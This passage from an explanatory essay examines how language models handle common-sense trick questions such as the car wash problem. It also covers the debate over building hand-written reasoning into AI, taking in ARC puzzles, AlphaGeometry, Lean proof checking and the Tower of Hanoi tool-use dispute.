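| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 |
| People | 96.5% | 9.8% | 87 |

A perfect reasoner would have a difference of 100 points, and a model that always chose the cautious option would have 0. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement but often acted as if there were one when there wasn't. On these new questions, the best models came close to people or matched them, so their improvement extends beyond one famous example. Models did worst on questions like the car wash, in which an object has to be at the destination. In a separate set of 142 scenarios, 14 models averaged 61.5% on that type and more than 80% on every other type.

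### A test designed to make models fail

Models do much worse on a later set of questions. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,145 requests that are impossible for a common-sense reason but contain enough numbers that a model might try to calculate an answer. (Zheng Wu is not KataGo's David Wu.) For example, someone might want to carry water with a slotted spoon, or refuel a battery-electric car at a petrol station. To succeed, a model had to point out the problem and not produce a plan.

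Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5%. Eight of the 12 models scored below 30%. Scores fell as the requests contained more numbers, much as older models' scores fell when GSM-Symbolic added irrelevant clauses.

The researchers tried each request on a strong model, rewrote those it handled well to make the problem less obvious, and kept versions that it failed. The figures therefore don't estimate how often models make such mistakes in everyday use. Their method resembles the search for weaknesses in KataGo, except that the finished questions stay the same for every model. This worst-case test shows that people could still find many common-sense questions that the leading models of spring 2026 failed.

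Models often noticed the problem but went ahead anyway. GLM-5.1 did so on 44% of all requests and Claude Opus 4.7 on 13.5%. Wu and colleagues took these cases from four models and asked the models about the underlying fact without the surrounding task. All four answered correctly more than 90% of the time. They conclude that the models have the necessary common sense but fail to apply it.

That conclusion is sound for the retested cases, but in all of them the model had already noticed the problem. The retest left out the requests that a model had carried out without any sign of doubt, which made up over half the total for five of the 12 models. Some of those failures could be due to missing knowledge.

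If a model already has the knowledge, a better prompt might be enough to bring it out. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 85% on the car wash question when the prompt made it state the situation and the task before answering. Adding facts about the user's car and where it was parked raised the score only to 30%. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the same method gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a perfect score in 100 trials when used alone, but only 0% to 30% when included in long instructions like those a commercial product might use.

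Wu and colleagues also got much better scores from two models by telling them to check whether a request was feasible. But every request in their test has something wrong with it, so the test doesn't penalize a model for becoming too suspicious. Li and colleagues could measure excess suspicion with their pairs. One prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on questions with a hidden requirement, but did not make the model better at telling when a requirement applied. Only one of the 12 prompt and model combinations they tested on the pairs helped.

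The original car wash question is now a poor test because its answer is widely available online. Even so, when Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car* later surveyed 35 models, 22 chose walking and 12 chose driving. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, Claude Opus 4.8 chose driving and explained that the car has to be at the car wash, but one reply to a famous question is very little evidence.

### Whether people do any better

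People fall for trick questions too, so a model's mistake doesn't by itself show that it lacks common sense. Wunderlich had a survey company ask 10,000 people the car wash question, and only 71.5% chose driving. They did better than most of the models in his test but worse than the seven that got at least eight out of ten right.

The survey probably underestimates what people can do, because it appeared inside phone apps as an alternative to watching an advert and respondents had no reason to think carefully. The volunteers who checked Li and colleagues' questions had some training and chose correctly about 97% of the time when a requirement applied. That figure is somewhat too high, because the researchers kept only questions that the volunteers largely agreed on.

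Wunderlich remarks that GPT-5, with seven correct answers out of ten, was about as reliable as the average person. But the two figures measure different things. About seven in ten people saw the point, and those who did would presumably give the same answer again, whereas GPT-5 gave different answers to the same question.

A system fails the test of human robustness introduced for Go if a person of ordinary skill would consistently and intentionally do better. The 33 models that never said "drive" clearly fail, while the best models on Li and colleagues' pairs probably pass. Wu and colleagues give no human scores, so their results don't show whether people would do better, and people might well overlook some of the better-hidden problems.

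### Joining a reasoner like Cyc to a language model

Lenat and Marcus proposed combining the two approaches so that each would make up for the other's weaknesses. A language model would translate English into Cyc's logic, a task Cyc had never done well. Cyc would check the model's statements, draw further conclusions from them and show its reasoning. It could also write out millions or billions of obvious truths for future models to learn from.

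Cyc's team asked GPT-3 to translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The translation looked right at first, but it mistakenly described the date, rather than the person, as touching the object. The team thought it might still be easier for Cyc to correct such a garbled translation than to translate the original English.

Lenat died in August 2023, a month after finishing the paper. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* takes up the argument that language models need to be paired with a system that reasons, but points out that Cyc is proprietary and complex. Nobody seems to have published a system that combines Cyc itself with a modern language model.

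The results on altered questions suggest that checking each answer against explicit rules is a more promising part of the proposal than training on additional obvious truths. Such training would help a model that lacks those truths, but many of the failures above occurred in models that could state the relevant fact when asked and still didn't use it. For the car wash question, one rule would be enough: to wash something at a place, you must bring it there. A program that applied this rule would recommend driving at any distance, and the same rule would cover washing a bicycle or a dog.

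The rule would help only if the language model translated the question correctly. If the translation included the trip but left out its purpose, the reasoner could not rule out walking.

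## The same tasks with hand-written tools and without them

Researchers have attempted several other tasks with and without hand-written reasoning. Visual puzzles, olympiad geometry and the Tower of Hanoi are among the best documented. The results bear on an old argument about how much knowledge people should build into a learning machine.

### Sutton, Brooks and Marcus

The best-known case against building human knowledge into programs is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton describes a pattern that recurred over 70 years of research, including work on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers put what they know about a problem into a program, and it improves at once. Later it stops improving, and a program with less human knowledge overtakes it by using more computation for search or learning. Sutton advises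 against building in even simple ideas about space, objects or symmetry, because the world is endlessly more complicated than such ideas.

Sutton would therefore expect a system with a hand-written tool to lead for a while and then lose to one without it, though he doesn't say how long this takes. His examples are about winning matches and making fewer errors on average. Go fits his history well, but KataGo still lost to amateurs who built rings of stones, so his lesson may hold for strength without extending to robustness.

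About a week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that the human contribution had only moved to other parts of the work. Convolutional networks can recognise an object anywhere in a picture because people designed them to, and a network that had to learn this would need far more computation. People also choose and label the training data. Brooks thinks this builds in knowledge just as much as writing a rule does, and he wants researchers to count the total cost, including electricity.

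Nearly any success would fit Brooks's position, since somebody always designed something, so it is more useful to ask how specific the human contribution was. Sutton accepts convolution as a small, general assumption, and later image networks dropped even that. The ring positions that Wu added to KataGo's training are much more specific, because they are useful only for Go.

Gary Marcus argues for combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning, meaning explicit rules, logic or computer code. In his 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he says that networks learn well but generalise weakly, while symbolic systems do the reverse. He would expect a combination to be more reliable than a larger network alone. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) makes the academic version of this case and calls the approach a "broad church".

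Marcus's main recent example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he reports that its leaked source code has a central file of 3,167 lines, with 486 branch points nested up to 12 levels deep. He concludes that Claude Code is better because of this symbolic part and not because of scaling. But the leak can't establish that without tests of the same model without the surrounding code, and of an older model with it. Many of the branches may also do routine work, such as handling settings, that has little to do with reasoning.

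Marcus also counts any use of a code interpreter as symbolic AI. By that definition, a network that writes and runs its own program supports both Marcus, because the program is symbolic, and Sutton, because nobody built it in. Separating their predictions requires checking whether a person or the network wrote the reasoning.

### ARC: from hand-written operations to reasoning in text

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. The rule might be to keep only the largest shape, or to draw as many red squares as there are blue ones. Chollet intended the puzzles to need only basic human notions, including objects, counting, simple geometry and the idea that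 something can have a goal. Sutton says that people should not build much the same ideas into AI systems.

The winner of the first competition, in 2020, who used the name icecuber, wrote 142 operations on grids by hand, such as cropping to an object or reflecting it. A program then searched for combinations of these operations that turned every example input into its output. It solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles, far more than any neural network at the time. There are about 400 million possible sequences of four operations, so the program couldn't search sequences much longer than that. It also couldn't solve a puzzle that needed an operation nobody had written.

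*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) explains that DreamCoder uses a network to guide, and so shorten, its search through a small programming language designed by people. Other systems had a general language model write the programs in Python, so they weren't limited to a prepared list of operations. In 2024 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt solved about half of a public test set by having GPT-4o write thousands of programs for each puzzle and keeping those that reproduced the examples. The 2026 study's system first describes patterns in words, then turns the description into a Python function.

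Running a program on the examples checks exactly whether it solves them, but not whether it will solve the new grid. Suppose the task is to keep the largest shape, and that shape happens to be blue in every example. A program that keeps the blue shape also passes, but it gives the wrong answer if the largest shape in the new grid is another color.

Reasoning models made both kinds of program less important. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3, whose training had included public ARC puzzles, solved 75.7% of a hidden set of ARC puzzles by reasoning in text. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, was meant to resist brute-force search, and its puzzles often combine several rules. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that the best models scored 3.0% and icecuber's program 1.6%. By September 2026 OpenAI's self-reported score was 95.0%.

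Sutton would have predicted something close to this. The library of operations won in 2020 and was nearly useless five years later, while general models improved without anyone writing ARC operations for them. Brooks's objection is harder to dismiss here than it seems, because companies don't disclose how many ARC-like puzzles their models are trained on. If people wrote a generator that produced such puzzles by the million, they would have supplied the notions of object and symmetry through the training data.

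ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small interactive games instead of fixed grids. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls and the goal. People can solve every game, whereas the best model at release scored about 0.5%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% on its Provider Adapter harness.

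A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. The Standard harness doesn't depend on which company made the model. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features for managing context, the material a model can take into account at once. In a long game, such features can determine which earlier observations the model still sees.

Both scores date from the same day, so the 37-point difference doesn't reflect progress over time. The model solved nearly all the games when different software managed its context, so many of its failures on the Standard harness didn't come from a fixed inability in the network. Managing context would help with a long programming job as much as with a game, which makes it closer to tree search than to a ladder reader, and the higher score doesn't show that OpenAI wrote in the solutions. The 99.9% doesn't establish a lead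 over other companies' models either, since they might also gain from software made for them. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure to compare.

### Olympiad geometry

Geometry allows a cleaner comparison, because researchers have measured the hand-written part alone and with a language model. Trieu Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind described AlphaGeometry in *Solving Olympiad Geometry without Human Demonstrations* (2024). Its deduction engine starts with the facts in a problem and applies hand-written rules, such as those for equal angles in a circle. A second part of the engine solves equations about angles, lengths and ratios. The engine keeps adding facts until it reaches the required conclusion or finds nothing new.

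The engine often gets stuck because the proof needs a point that isn't in the diagram. Suppose a triangle $ABC$ has $AB = AC$, and the engine has to prove that the angles at $B$ and $C$ are equal without a rule for that case. A person might add the midpoint $D$ of $BC$. The three sides of triangle $ABD$ then equal those of triangle $ACD$, so the angles at $B$ and $C$ are equal. One could add endless different points, and AlphaGeometry's language model suggests which to try. If the engine still can't finish the proof, the model suggests another.

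The table shows the results on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Deduction rules alone | 7 |
| Deduction rules and algebra (the full engine) | 14 |
| Full engine, with GPT-4 suggesting points | 15 |
| Full engine, with hand-written advice on adding points | 18 |
| Full engine, with AlphaGeometry's language model | 25 |
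| Average gold medallist | 25.9 |

Both parts were necessary, since the engine alone solved fewer than half the problems and the language model doesn't write proofs in this system. But hand-coded tools could have solved more problems on their own. Another team later added an algebraic method from the 1970s to the engine and solved 21 problems without any neural network.

The engine also produced the language model's training data. The researchers ran it on random diagrams and collected about 100 million theorems with proofs, so the model needed no human examples. This supports Brooks's argument, since human knowledge of geometry reached the network through data generated by hand-written rules. Scientific American and Marcus both treat AlphaGeometry as an example of neurosymbolic AI. The magazine quotes one computer scientist who calls the combination a "two-headed beast", and it adds that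 an all-purpose system of this sort would be very hard to build.

AlphaGeometry 2, which Yuri Chervonyi and colleagues described in 2025, solved 42 of 50 olympiad problems. The first version solved 27 of the same 50, and the new engine alone solved 16. A better language model and search accounted for much of the improvement, but people also extended the formal language in which the system receives problems. Even with those extensions, six of the eight failures were problems that the language couldn't express.

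In July 2025, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reached the gold-medal standard at that year's olympiad. They solved five of the six problems, including the geometry problem, and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Nobody had to translate the questions, and neither model used a geometry engine, a specialised tool that had been indispensable about 18 months earlier.

One geometry problem is too few to show that the general models had become as reliable in this field as AlphaGeometry 2. Someone also has to check a proof written in ordinary language for mistakes. The deductions of AlphaGeometry 2's engine follow from its rules, so a finished proof is correct if the rules are correct and the problem has been translated properly.

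Proof checkers offer that assurance for mathematics in general. Lean, the most widely used, is a programming language in which a small, trusted program checks every step of a proof. Lean can also help train systems, because it checks whether their proofs work without a person having to read them. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way.

Lean is still useful for checking proofs in 2026, even though models no longer need it to find many of them. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. The company reportedly warned, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and the coverage of it, that results without a formal proof could contain errors. Lean only has to check these proofs, whereas AlphaGeometry's engine also helped find them. But Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the original conjecture, so if a model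 translates the conjecture slightly wrongly, Lean will accept a valid proof of a different theorem.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move $n$ disks, one moves the top $n-1$ to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the other $n-1$ on top of it. The number of moves is therefore

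$$M(n) = 2M(n-1)+1 = 2^n-1.$$

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves without making any single move harder to choose. Like column addition, the puzzle tests whether a model can keep following a simple procedure.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. The models had to list every move without using tools. They did well with few disks, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight and soon reached zero. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they were well under their output limit. Including the correct algorithm in the prompt made no meaningful difference.

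In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) objected that the test had confused reasoning with writing out a long answer. Claude Opus wrote most of the reply, as Lawsen acknowledges. The models' outputs sometimes included a statement that they were stopping to keep the answer short. Lawsen prompted several models to write a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded. He ran few trials, though, and the program is a standard exercise that was surely in the models' training data.

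His calculation of output limits weakens the objection. He estimates 10 tokens per move, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks, well beyond the point where the models failed. Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version that with eight disks, the first wrong move usually came at around move 40 of 255. A model that had only stopped early would have left a correct but unfinished list of moves.

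Another of their results is even harder to explain by length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks, but fewer than 50 with 12. Anyone following the procedure for the shortest solution would make the same first 1,023 moves in both puzzles, because the 12-disk solution starts by moving the smallest 10 disks to the peg where they end up in the 10-disk puzzle.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, with each request starting from the current position. The model still struggled with about eight disks or more. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the solution.

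Song, Yue and Zhang (2025) let models use tools in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*. The table shows how many of DeepSeek-R1's five attempts succeeded and Lawsen's estimate of the tokens needed to list the moves. The scratchpad let the model save its progress and continue in a new answer, up to five times.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | No tool | Scratchpad | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
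| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 11 | 2,047 | 20,470 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The output limit of about 64,000 tokens would explain the failure at 13 disks without a tool, but not the failure at nine. Giving the models extra room on a scratchpad didn't help, but letting them run a program removed the problem entirely. These models could write the procedure but couldn't reliably carry it out themselves.

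The critics were right about another puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents share a boat. An actor may not be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Shojaee and colleagues had tested six or more pairs with a boat for three, which is impossible to solve. They removed those cases, but pointed out that the models they tested had mostly failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

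When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded with as many as 100 pairs. This is much less impressive than it sounds, because with a boat for four, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this moves all 100 pairs safely in 197 crossings. Gemini had far more trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, which has no such easy pattern.

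The models in these tests date from 2025, and newer ones are much better at long addition, so the results don't show that current models would fail at eight disks. But *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends this kind of test to nine puzzles and to models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and still argues that reasoning breaks down as problems grow.

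A model can solve a very long puzzle if people structure the work. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a solution to the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. At one error in every thousand moves, a model would finish 10 disks about 36% of the time and would essentially never finish 20. The researchers therefore told the model the strategy, asked for one move at a time, and chose each move by a vote among repeated answers. As in Mohsenvand's column addition, the network supplied small steps while hand-written code kept track of progress through the task.

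Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools deliberately. They compare the test to an exam in which students integrate by hand because the teacher, who already has the answer, wants to know what they understand. This is a sensible way to study a network, but someone who only needs the puzzle solved has no reason to forbid Python. Energy use is another practical reason to allow tools. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus cites a hybrid system that used nearly a hundred times less energy than the neural systems it was compared with and, in his view, vindicates the Apple paper. He concedes that the system was built for one purpose and that the approach is "not a panacea".

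### Who writes the tool, and who decides to use it

AlphaGeometry's engine, a calculator and a program for the Tower of Hanoi are all exact, but people do different amounts of the work in each case.

| Arrangement | Who writes the reasoning | Who decides when to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in tool, such as AlphaGeometry's engine | people | people |
| General tool, such as a calculator or an image zoom | people | the model |
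| Self-written program, such as Python for the Tower of Hanoi | the model | the model, or people who ask for a program |

A built-in tool always runs, so the model can't skip it. It fails on problems it wasn't designed to handle, like the six geometry problems that AlphaGeometry 2 couldn't take as input. The learned part can also make a mistake that the tool doesn't catch.

In *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in a Sudoku solver. Hand-written code keeps a list of the digits still possible in each cell, and a small network crosses off those it predicts are impossible. If that doesn't settle the puzzle, the code picks an unfinished cell, fills in the digit the network ranks highest, and continues. When the network detects a contradiction, the code starts again.

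After training on only 1,000 puzzles and their rotations, reflections and relabellings, the system solved 99.999% of 422,786 hard test puzzles. It gave a wrong answer in 4 of 1.27 million evaluations, and in the other failures it gave no answer. Here the hand-written search makes up for an imperfect learned step. But the network determines whether a puzzle is solved, so its errors can lead to wrong answers. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, so a few lines of code that checked the finished grid would have caught all four wrong answers.

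A model that decides for itself whether to use a tool may not call it, as was usually the case with o4-mini's zoom on the altered pictures, or may call it and ignore the result. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) tested six models on five sets of questions about pictures, and intervened to find out whether the returned images affected the answers. Some models called tools without using the results, while others used the results but planned their calls badly. Most of the gain in accuracy came from a minority that did both well, so a higher overall score doesn't show that a typical call helped.

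A model can also rely on a tool too much. *From Proof to Program* (2025) found that tools raised the accuracy of final answers by up to 19.3 percentage points but made the reasoning shallower, and that the reasoning became less coherent as models called tools more often. This happened even when the model chose the right tool and the tool worked. For instance, a program can confirm that a claim holds for the first million whole numbers, which doesn't prove the claim, though the final answer may still be right. Developers can train models to decide when to run code by rewarding correct final answers, but such a reward would not discourage this overreliance.

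A program the model writes itself can handle the widest range of problems, because nobody has to anticipate them, but the model must then set up the whole problem on its own. Song and colleagues give an example in Blocks World, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. DeepSeek-R1's programs worked in all five attempts at every size from 3 to 13 blocks, while programs by DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before answering, worked in only one of five attempts at every size. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew when the models didn't use a program, but size made no difference when they did, presumably because a program is either right for all these sizes or wrong for all of them.

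On Checker Jumping, where red and blue checkers swap sides along a row, all four models failed every time, even with Python and three checkers of each colour. There are only 140 ways to arrange those checkers and the empty space, so a short program could try everything. The models must have written the wrong program or given its output in a form that the test rejected. (The study also reports that R1's programs solved River Crossing with seven or more pairs. With the boat sizes it says it used, those puzzles have no solution, so those scores should be set aside.)

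Most of the scores in this section are averages over problems that nobody chose to defeat the particular system. A fixed set of hard olympiad problems is much more like a strong tournament than like the attacks on KataGo. The Tower of Hanoi is partly an exception, because a correct program works for every number of disks, so an opponent can't find a size that defeats it. An opponent could still change the wording of the question. A model that writes a correct program for the standard puzzle may write the same one when the question forbids moves between two of the pegs, and Python will run it without reporting an error.
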